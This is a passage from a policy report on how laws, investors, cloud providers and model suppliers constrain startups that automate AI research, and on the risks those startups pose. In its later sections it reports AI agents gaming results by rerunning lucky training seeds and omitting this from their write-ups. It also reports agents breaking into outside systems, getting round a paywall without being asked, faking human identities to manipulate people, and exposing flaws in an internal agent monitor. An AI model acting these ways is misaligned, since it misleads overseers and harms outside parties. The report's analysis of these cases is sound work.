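California's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year, with the first assessment due by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether the definitions still fit current technology, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that a company meets a definition. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

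The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explained the review as a response to the risk that more and more developers would pass the compute threshold. However, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed below the threshold, so the department may instead have to explain why the law does not cover many frontier models.

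The review could also consider startups, because the department must ask whether "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with $1.2 billion from investors is well resourced by ordinary standards, but the present definition measures resources by revenue. The review could recommend counting capital or research spending as well.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) identifies which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some means of checking them. The report also lists recursive self-improvement among the new problems that California will have to address. One of its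 writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

This is a sensible defense of a modest law, but most of the evidence will come from companies that already publish a lot. Outsiders know almost nothing about Discovery Loop, so the state would learn more from one summary of internal use there.

### Federal opposition

The federal government has tried to discourage these laws. Shortly before New York's governor signed RAISE, the White House issued an executive order that, Skadden reports, supported a "minimally burdensome" national system and called on the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. CSIS describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI. Illinois passed its law anyway, about half a year after the order.

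An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress would have to override the states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

WilmerHale contrasts Newsom's signing of new AI bills in September 2026 with that month's White House meeting, where AI executives endorsed self-regulation. Voluntary promises might replace some state duties for the companies that signed the White House Accord. If a court struck down SB 53, the new entrants would lose the few duties that might apply to them and would have no accord commitments as a substitute.

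### Example Labs in three cases

In the first case, Example Labs keeps every model below 10^26 FLOP. It runs its 10,000 small experiments and trains one larger model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which it uses to direct the research. It is not a frontier developer, so neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires it to have a safety policy or report incidents. If an engineer warns that the agents are hiding their work from the monitoring software, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer from dismissal. Example Labs could stay in this position for years while spending its entire $650 million.

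In the second case, the company starts a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2027, costing about $230 million, and uses the model only for its own research. It becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run, and must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the rights of any covered employees. But because it has no revenue, it does not have to give the state a safety policy or a summary of the risks from internal use, and it faces no fine under SB 53 for hiding an incident.

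A company can also easily comply with the ban on misleading statements by saying nothing. It takes a small legal risk if it publishes a detailed account of its safeguards that turns out to be wrong, though SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It takes almost no risk if it only promises to "prioritize safety", because such a promise is very hard to prove false.

In the third case, Example Labs begins selling its research agent in 2028 and takes in $600 million that year, including sales in New York and Illinois. On January 1, 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer in California, and in New York too if customers there use the frontier model. It must then publish and follow a safety policy. If Illinois also counts it as large from that date, the audit requirement begins on April 1.

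The fines are still small for a company of this size. At H100 rental prices, California's maximum fine of $1 million would pay for about 11 hours on the 32,000 chips needed to train such a model in three months. Fines for several violations would add up, and customers might care more about a public lawsuit than about the fine. If Example Labs assesses the risks of using its model internally and follows the standard schedule, its first summary of those assessments would reach the Office of Emergency Services by the end of March 2029, two years after the training run began.

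## Conditions set by investors, cloud providers and model suppliers

Investors and suppliers could hurt a startup far more than a $1 million fine would. They can put any lawful condition the startup will accept into a contract, and they don't need a compute threshold or a legal definition of automated research to do so. The new startups' contracts are private, so investors and suppliers may have asked about safety even if an announcement doesn't mention it.

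### How an investor could set a safety condition

An investor can first raise safety concerns during due diligence, the checks it makes before a deal. These usually cover the company's finances, ownership and legal problems. An investor in Example Labs could also ask who has the authority to stop an experiment, or send a security expert to see whether the agents' computers can reach the internet. Poor findings might lead the investor to decline the deal, but they wouldn't oblige the company to change anything.

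Investors can write safety conditions into a contract as warranties or covenants. In a warranty, the company states that something is already true, for example that its agents have never broken into an outside system, and the investor may claim damages if the statement is false. A covenant is a promise about the future, such as publishing a safety policy within six months. Covenants are awkward to enforce, because an investor that owns 10% of a company and wins damages from it is in effect paying a tenth of them itself. Paying in stages avoids this problem, since the investor can withhold the second half of the money until an outside tester has examined the agents.

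After the deal, the lead investor often gets a seat on the board. Directors can question the chief executive and, with enough votes, replace them, though they owe their duties to the company rather than to the fund that nominated them. Larger investors usually have information rights, which entitle them to regular financial accounts. The parties could easily extend these rights to incident reports and test results.

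A startup is more likely to accept any of these conditions the more it needs the investor's money. The last column below is an estimate of those chances when investors are competing to join a round. A search in December 2026 found no data on safety terms in such deals.

| Type of condition | What it could mean at Example Labs | Would it survive a crowded round? |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Questions about isolation, monitoring and who can stop an experiment | Yes, but probably in a hurry |
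| Warranty | A statement that its agents have caused no serious incident | Yes, if the statement is true |
| Covenant | A published safety policy within six months | Only if the founders don't mind |
| Staged payment | Half the money after an outside test | Unlikely |
| Board seat | A director who asks about incidents | Often, for a lead investor |
| Information rights | Incident reports along with the accounts | Probably, for larger investors |

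### When investors compete for a place

At least two of the three startups had more willing investors than they needed. The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* cited a Financial Times report that Recursive's round might reach $1 billion. The round closed at $650 million. If investors really offered the full $1 billion, Recursive turned down $350 million, which would have been enough to replace seven investors who each put in $50 million and insisted on an unwelcome safety condition. Dean says Discovery Loop's round was oversubscribed too.

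Lead investors have the most influence because they negotiate terms that other investors mostly accept. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the investment in Discovery Loop, joined by four other firms and more than 200 individuals. These individuals include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Small shareholders have little say over a company's experiments, though Hinton's name may reassure people.

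When many investors want to join a funding round, the founders can choose among them, so they can more easily find a director who knows about AI safety if they want one. Clune, who has lost sleep over superintelligence, might welcome such a director. But a condition that depends on the founders' goodwill doesn't constrain them much.

Investors may soon get another chance to set conditions, because a laboratory without revenue has to keep raising money. Mirendil announced its second round less than five months after its first. New investors can demand many conditions if a startup's results are disappointing. An outside check would be most useful after its agents make a breakthrough, but investors will then have less leverage because they will be competing even harder to fund it.

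National Law Review's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025), an article from the law firm Mintz, predicted that investors' due diligence and warranties would come to include the main elements of SB 53, even for startups that the law doesn't cover. It also predicted that red-teaming, protection of model parameters and whistleblower rights would become normal across the industry. This is plausible for a startup that sells to banks or hospitals, whose purchasing departments ask similar questions. It is less convincing for laboratories without customers, three of which have since raised about $3 billion in total with no published safety policy.

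### What the backers say in public

GV, which co-led Recursive's funding round, published an article praising the founders' "commitment to safety" and saying that the company's system will safely improve its own capabilities. GV writes that the system writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code, but the article includes no outside test or condition. DCVC, another investor, expects Recursive's AI to improve itself without continuous input from human researchers while the company prioritizes safety. SPC, a third backer, also writes of "prioritizing safety". Recursive made the same promise in almost the same words on its home page, so the investors may have repeated the company's description of itself.

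Amplify Partners published a much longer article on Recursive, mostly about the founders' research. Safety comes up only in abstracts of their papers. One describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrote its own code and raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20% to 50%. Clune and the other researchers used human oversight and sandboxing, which isolates an agent's code from other computers. An investor could reasonably have asked whether Recursive would keep both precautions with $650 million to spend, and Amplify may have asked this.

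Discovery Loop's lead investor, Radical Ventures, describes the startup in *Discovery Loop* as a public benefit company whose AI will run thousands of experiments in parallel, and doesn't mention safety there. We found no public statements from Khosla, Greycroft, Nvidia or AMD about the safety of these investments.

Mirendil's backers mostly write about speed and access. In *Mirendil*, Hamid (2026) explains that the venture firm Kleiner Perkins invested because better models do better research, which produces better models, and writes, "The loop is the product." In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) give Andreessen Horowitz's reasons for investing. They mention safety only in noting that Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked advanced AI research along with weapons and cyberattacks, and they treat this restriction as a reason to fund an independent company.

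These articles are partly advertisements to future founders, so a fund has little reason to describe its tougher demands in them. But an investor that had obtained an independent safety test would probably want to mention it, since it would reflect well on both the fund and the startup. The lack of any such mention in the public statements is therefore weak evidence that none of these backers obtained one.

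### Codes for investors

In November 2023, the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published the best-known code for investors in AI startups, a set of voluntary commitments that General Catalyst and dozens of other venture firms signed. The commitments cover general good practice, such as forecasting a product's risks and testing it, and include no threshold for catastrophic capabilities. A search in December 2026 found no study of whether any investor code had changed how funds or startups behave.

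A fund could easily write a more demanding code, for example one that requires every company that trains models or runs research agents to complete METR's free template within six months of an investment. If several funds did this, each would have less reason to fear losing a deal over it.

### What a public benefit corporation owes

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation. If it is incorporated in Delaware, as many startups are, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A disinterested director who makes an informed decision meets this duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

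The second item on that list could include anyone a runaway agent might harm, but those people can't sue to enforce the balancing duty. In Delaware, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a private company can do so. At the $10 billion valuation reportedly under discussion last August, 2% of Discovery Loop would be worth $200 million. Hinton almost certainly couldn't sue alone, though a group of investors might reach 2%.

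A Delaware benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit. A company founded in August 2026 could wait until the summer of 2028 to issue its first report. Unless its charter requires more, it doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone outside the company check it.

Benefit corporation status is also easy to lose. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of shareholders end it, and Musk's xAI gave up its Nevada benefit corporation status in 2024. Even companies that keep the status have no duty under it to test a model or pause an experiment. Anthropic is a benefit corporation too, but its safety obligations come from elsewhere.

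### Why a backer might not insist

Shareholders aren't normally liable for harm their company causes. If Example Labs' agents did $5 billion of damage, a fund that had invested $50 million could lose $50 million.

Suppose the fund thinks its $50 million investment will be worth $200 million on average, for an expected profit of $150 million. If insisting on a safety condition creates a 20% chance that the founders will choose another investor, the fund gives up $30 million of expected profit. To make up for that, the condition would have to raise the stake's expected value by about 19%, to $237.5 million, because 0.8 × ($237.5 million − $50 million) = $150 million. Preventing accidents might raise the value that much at a company with customers to lose. At a laboratory that sells nothing, most of the benefit would go to people with no stake in it, and this calculation doesn't count their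 benefit.

Reputation gives investors some further reason to care about safety, since a venture firm that backed a company responsible for a disaster might struggle to raise its next fund. A long investment horizon should also make them care more, but venture funds typically aim to return their investors' money within about ten years, and a startup's valuation can rise fivefold in five months, as Mirendil's reportedly did.

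Large companies have stronger reasons than venture funds to care about the safety of the startups they back. Alphabet would lose far more than its stake if a startup's agents disrupted the internet, or if an accident led governments to restrict all AI research. Alphabet or one of its subsidiaries has invested in all three startups, so it could cover the whole group without a new law by asking each for the same basic safety policy.

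However, Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic, which compete with the startups. The founders of Discovery Loop might reasonably refuse to send regular reports on their experiments to Alphabet, which they had just left. Information rights are therefore the most awkward condition for Alphabet, though they are otherwise among the easiest to get. A neutral tester who told investors only whether the startup had passed would be more acceptable.

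Nvidia has a different conflict of interest because it has invested in Recursive and Mirendil and also sells the chips that automated research uses. A safety condition that paused experiments would also interrupt some of its chip sales. The Next Web (2026) interpreted Nvidia's and AMD's investments in Recursive as a sign that both companies expected self-improving AI to generate chip sales in the near future.

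### What a cloud provider can see and do

A cloud provider can count chip-hours and notice unusual traffic to other networks, so it might detect an agent attacking another company before the laboratory does. But billing records don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The provider doesn't normally read its customers' code or data, and few customers would accept a contract that allowed it to.

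Standard cloud contracts generally let the provider suspend a customer who attacks other computers or puts the provider's systems at risk, but they don't generally require a customer to test models for dangerous capabilities. Amazon mentioned no safety condition when it announced its agreement with Recursive, although the contract is private and may contain one.

Amazon can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021 it gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance. In both cases the customer's conduct was already a public scandal, and a startup's experiments rarely attract that kind of attention.

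Amazon also has a large financial interest in Recursive's experiments. Its head of startups, Jason Bennett, said in the announcement that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", because each research loop generates the next experiment. A supplier that expects a customer's demand to grow this way will hesitate to cut that customer off over a doubtful result.

The two companies also plan to develop infrastructure together for large-scale automated research. This could be the most promising part of the deal for safety, because Amazon's engineers could isolate the infrastructure from the internet and add tamper-proof logs and an emergency stop. These features would also protect Amazon's other customers, so Amazon would have a commercial reason to include them. Neither company has said whether the plan does.

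Discovery Loop, by contrast, has written its own software for scheduling experiments and storing files. Dean writes that this gives the company complete control over when and where its experiments run. The software probably also makes it easier to switch providers, which would weaken any condition a single provider tried to impose.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. The proposal would not have given the government information about US startups.

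### Model suppliers' terms

A startup that runs its agents on another company's model also depends on that company. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, quotes Anthropic's commercial terms as forbidding customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train competing models without Anthropic's express approval. ConductAtlas dates the version it analyzed to June 2025 and notes that Anthropic may suspend a customer without liability. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same clause on competing products and models.

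Anthropic's terms for individual users go further. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a ban on using Claude to develop competing products, including to train "any" AI models, and calls it absurdly broad. One reader jokes in a reply that they used Claude to help adapt an open model and hope Anthropic won't find out.

Other developers have similar rules. OpenAI and Google have forbidden customers to use their services to develop competing models, and xAI's business terms have extended the ban to any product similar to its own. Mirendil plans a product that automates AI research with models built for the purpose, so all of these bans would probably apply if it used the suppliers' models to build it. Discovery Loop wrote in August that it would use frontier models, but did not say whose or whether it had permission.

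The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended its ban to the Wall Street Journal as standard among model providers and a way to keep frontier AI from foreign adversaries. In the same coverage, Bornstein called the large laboratories "rational economic actors" for refusing to help customers improve their own models. The clause's history partly supports Bornstein's view. Anthropic already had it in its commercial terms in January 2024, well before its models could do much AI research, so the clause can't have begun as a response to automated research.

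The known cases of enforcement were also mainly about competition, and neither depended on whether the customer had a safety policy. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding startup Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access for breaking Anthropic's terms.

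### The filter in Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried technical enforcement by releasing Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that check each request for forbidden topics. One classifier looked for the development of frontier language models. For most forbidden topics, Fable passed the request to a weaker model and told the user. For frontier model development, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

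The technical argument for secrecy was that people running automated attacks on a filter need to know which attempts have failed, and a visible refusal tells them, as the LessWrong post points out. But secrecy also prevented users from reporting mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request had triggered the filter might conclude that the idea was bad. The problem would be especially hard to diagnose in an automated loop, because its tests would reject many of the weakened suggestions and the company would see only that its agents were succeeding less often.

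Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologized and made the filter visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the filter targets work such as building pretraining pipelines, systems for training on many machines, and AI chips. Users of Anthropic's apps get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. A company that connects its own software to Fable gets a refusal with a reason, and can program that software to send the request to another model.

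The visible filter is therefore a fairly small obstacle for a startup's research agents. The software can switch models in seconds, and Opus 4.8 was among the best models available only weeks before. One reader of the LessWrong post had triggered the switch by asking for a check of the mathematics in a published paper, and found the older model's answer good. Like the compute thresholds, the filter mainly targets large training runs, so an agent that improves a small model through thousands of short experiments might seldom trigger it.

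Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build similarly dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". But the filter blocks requests regardless of who sends them, so a startup with excellent safeguards gets the same refusal as one with none. The filter therefore gives Example Labs no reason to write a safety policy.

The restriction also leaves Anthropic free to use its best model for its own research. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, arguing that this advances the frontier and worsens the imbalance of power. Mirendil's chief executive, Neyshabur, complained that concentrating such abilities slows science. His company stands to gain customers from the restriction, though his objection may still be right.

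In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz thinks the restriction may be motivated more by competition than by safety, and considers it legitimate either way. It is legitimate in that Anthropic is free to choose its customers, but it would be more convincing as a safety measure if a competitor could get an exemption by showing that its research was safe.

It isn't clear whether the filter still exists. In September 2026, the introduction to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 described safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but didn't mention one for AI development. The card also describes a program that relaxes the biology safeguards for organizations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic could do the same for AI research and require a safety policy, outside tests and incident reports in return for full access. It wouldn't have to change its commercial terms, which already allow it to approve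 competing uses.

Such an arrangement would make Anthropic the judge of its own competitors, and many startups would refuse it. They could instead run their agents on an open model, which would be a few months behind the best models but which no supplier could take away.

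## How much risk smaller research labs pose

A startup that runs its agents on an open model doesn't need a supplier's permission, and it can spend its whole budget without crossing a compute threshold. This matters only if its research could do serious harm. The argument for concern has two premises: AI systems can find important improvements to training, and finding them takes much less computation than training a frontier model. If both are true, a small lab could make AI much more capable, or cause an accident while trying, without being subject to any of the rules.

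AI agents speed up good researchers but are still poor researchers on their own, and some discoveries show their full value only in very large training runs. For now, large developers pose most of the risk. Startups add less, though outsiders would struggle to notice if that changed.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens.

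METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

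The estimate also depends on how METR analyzes the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

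METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. By Amdahl's law, agents that did 42% of the research infinitely fast would produce the same speedup, so people could still be doing most of the work. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

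Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR had to leave out most of its best evidence. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR criticized the redactions even though it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by doing so, which makes the rest of its assessment more credible.

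Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public data can't show whether it will. But at least one well-informed forecast was too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A startup might not benefit as much from its agents as Anthropic did. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic's researchers had a very large amount of compute. Josh You estimates that in one quarter the company spent more than 20 times the total value of Recursive's Amazon contract, although much of that spending went to serving customers.

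### What agents can do on their own

The startups want agents to do more than assist people, but agents have done much worse in tests where they worked alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training technique. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

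On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline. But it also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded changes outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. This works because training is partly random. If the results of 20 identical runs are normally distributed, the best will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, even though the method hasn't improved. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

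Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model tested, which Owen and Bye attribute mostly to memory, but neither model matched the paper's result. Agents evidently have trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a broader kind of research, in which the agents could not judge their success by a single number. The agents wrote two papers, trying to match researchers' unpublished work, and those researchers scored the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

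The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents had six days but gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and they left more than half of their $3,000 in model credits unspent. When automated reviewers criticized their papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

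Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model and software and found nearly all the same failures.

Other tests also point to poor judgment as the main weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) goes further than Kirgis and colleagues by having an agent choose the research question. It reports that the agent completed five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers placed the papers around workshop level, below the main track of a conference, and rated their novelty low. In tests by METR, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*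 (2026).

Agents do better when someone has already worked out the method. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI says this saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues write that Luna's 81-page safety document doesn't mention Sol's contribution, so even a large developer may leave automated research out of its official documentation.

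These tests are reassuring about a laboratory with many agents and few good researchers, but less so about Discovery Loop, whose founders are among the most experienced people in the field. The founders can choose the questions and throw out false results themselves, so the company is more like a small version of Anthropic than like an agent working alone.

A startup can also try many more times. Epoch AI's test used 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $8,200 at $2.74 an hour, so Example Labs could repeat it about 60,000 times for $500 million. If only one attempt in a thousand produced a method as good as SDPO, the company would have about 60 such methods. It would also have tens of thousands of write-ups with claims of success, so it would need a cheap and reliable way to tell which claims were true.

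### What the startups have shown

Recursive's published results are on problems where a computer can measure improvement automatically. Its system improved small models and wrote faster programs for Nvidia's chips. Kirgis and colleagues list similar results from elsewhere, including a search by Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline at training a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. They also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying system that Clune helped develop before Recursive, kept parts of its search process fixed. None of these results required an agent to decide what was worth studying.

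Discovery Loop has announced a lot of activity but no benchmark results. Jeff Dean writes that the company runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), an article from the financial news site HedgeCo, quotes his claim that the company is "at least 10x as productive per person" as what its staff have seen elsewhere. Taken literally, this means its 43 people are doing the work of at least 430. Dean bases the claim on "various metrics" but doesn't name them.

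People are often wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's models are far better and might well speed programmers up, but programmers might still misjudge by how much. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

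Suppose each of Dean's 5,000 improvement loops tested one useless change, and random variation made one in 20 look like an improvement. The company would then have 250 apparent successes and no progress. Dean's team surely knows about this problem and probably repeats the tests that matter, but it hasn't published its success rate or explained how it confirms a result. Discovery Loop may be far ahead of what agents achieved in the public tests, but nothing it has published so far establishes that.

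### How much compute a discovery takes

Some of the most important ideas in AI took very little computation to demonstrate. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The larger of their two main models took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, roughly 1/430,000 of the EU's threshold. One H100 could do that in 16 hours, for about $44. The researchers tried many other designs first, so the discovery cost much more, but it did not require an unusually large training run.

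The value of other ideas is hard to see at a small scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In his hypothetical figures, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale would see a 10% gain and might move on to something else.

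Davidson mainly considers whether this effect would slow an intelligence explosion driven by better software. He guesses that it would do so only slightly, given how often AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress. A startup is worse placed than a large company, because a single test at 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million. Example Labs could afford 34 such tests if it spent its $650 million on nothing else, so it could test only its few best ideas at that scale.

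Compute thresholds also look somewhat more useful for ideas that show their value only at large scale, because a startup that has to check its best discoveries in large runs may cross one. They are much less useful for ideas like the transformer, which already show their value in a small model.

A more general objection is that the supply of chips limits how many experiments anyone can run, however many researchers they have. Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. If these AIs had to share today's chips, many would spend their time waiting to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill think this debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they want experiments to settle it.

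The startups may provide one of those experiments, because they have excellent researchers and many agents but far fewer chips than Anthropic or Google. If one of them makes discoveries as quickly as the large companies, computing power matters less than the skeptics think, and the case for watching small laboratories becomes much stronger.

### Accidents during research

A company can cause an accident without making a great discovery. Testing a model or using it for research means running it, so the model can do harm before anyone releases it. An agent in a hacking test has a target and the tools to attack it, and a research agent has access to code and computers. Either can affect the outside world if someone leaves a network connection open.

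Several times in 2026, AI models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that models they were testing had entered other companies' systems.

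*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old website and used it to collaborate on their tasks. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human and obscures the real issues. That criticism is fair, and an agent that is only trying to finish its task can still do a lot of damage.

AI models can also overstep during ordinary office work. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to obtain vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude didn't access individual voter records.

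Almost all of these accidents happened at large developers, which run the most agents and do the most security testing. Suppose a large developer spends $4 billion a year on running agents internally, and Example Labs spends $50 million. If accidents are proportional to that spending, the large developer would have 80 accidents for every one at Example Labs. Example Labs would have as many only if its precautions were 80 times worse.

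Precautions can fail completely. One wrong setting can give an agent that was meant to be isolated access to the whole internet. That mistake is as easy to make in a company of 30 people as in a company of thousands, and a small company has fewer people who might notice it. The damage depends on how capable the agent is, and a startup can rent a model nearly as good as the ones the large developers use themselves.

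The British government's AI Security Institute doesn't develop frontier models, but it had an accident as well. During one of its security tests, agents created false human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. An organization can therefore lose control of an agent even if it specializes in security and didn't build the model itself.

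No accidents have been reported at startups, but some may have happened. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the website incident for many months before it became public. A startup with no customers might never have to tell anyone about an accident.

Outside testers have also concentrated on the large developers. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production system, but METR hasn't verified this. METR lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but none with the three startups. The startups may have better monitoring than OpenAI had, since they could design it from the beginning, or they may have none.

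### Discoveries that spread

A startup could run its own experiments safely and still discover something that others use dangerously. Discoveries spread when researchers publish papers, change jobs or talk to friends. A training method may be short enough to explain in one conversation, and it cannot be withdrawn once it is public.

How much a smaller laboratory's discovery matters depends on how much it improves training efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a 10% gain equals about 19 days of ordinary progress, and a threefold gain equals about seven months. A laboratory that found a new 10% gain every month would also reach a threefold improvement within a year if the gains combined fully, which they often don't.

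The companies with the most chips would benefit most from an idea that works better at larger scale. In Davidson's example, an idea that gave a startup a 10% gain in its small experiments could give a large developer a fourfold gain. Such an idea could reach large developers through the startups' existing connections, including their investors and the companies that see Discovery Loop's early results. If Google used the idea in a new model, Google's safety policy would at least apply to that model. If the startup published the idea, developers without a safety policy could use it too.

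But human researchers already publish improvements of this kind all the time. SDPO, which the agents in Epoch AI's test couldn't match, is described in a public paper. To pose a new kind of danger, a startup would have to make larger discoveries than other researchers, or make them much faster. The public evidence doesn't show that any of the three has done so. That could change quickly, and the startups are raising money on the expectation that it will.

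### Pressure on the large developers

A startup might also make the large developers less careful. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the loop because automating AI research first could give them a decisive advantage. Each new competitor strengthens that incentive, particularly one that employs a large developer's former staff and says it is moving faster.

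The claim can have this effect even if it is false. If executives at Google believe that Discovery Loop's researchers are ten times as productive as their own, they may give their agents more freedom. The startups' secrecy makes this worse, because competitors can't easily find out that a claim is exaggerated.

There is little sign yet that competition from startups has led larger labs to weaken their safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, before any of the three startups had launched publicly. Anthropic already faced plenty of pressure from OpenAI and Google, and a company of 43 people has probably not added much to it.

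The startups face more pressure than they put on other developers. A large developer can delay an experiment for a month and still have revenue from its customers. A startup without revenue has to impress investors before its money runs out, and it has promised them research that involves fewer people. Having a person decide which results to trust will seem hard to justify if a competitor appears to manage without one.

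## Proposals to cover smaller developers, and the case against them

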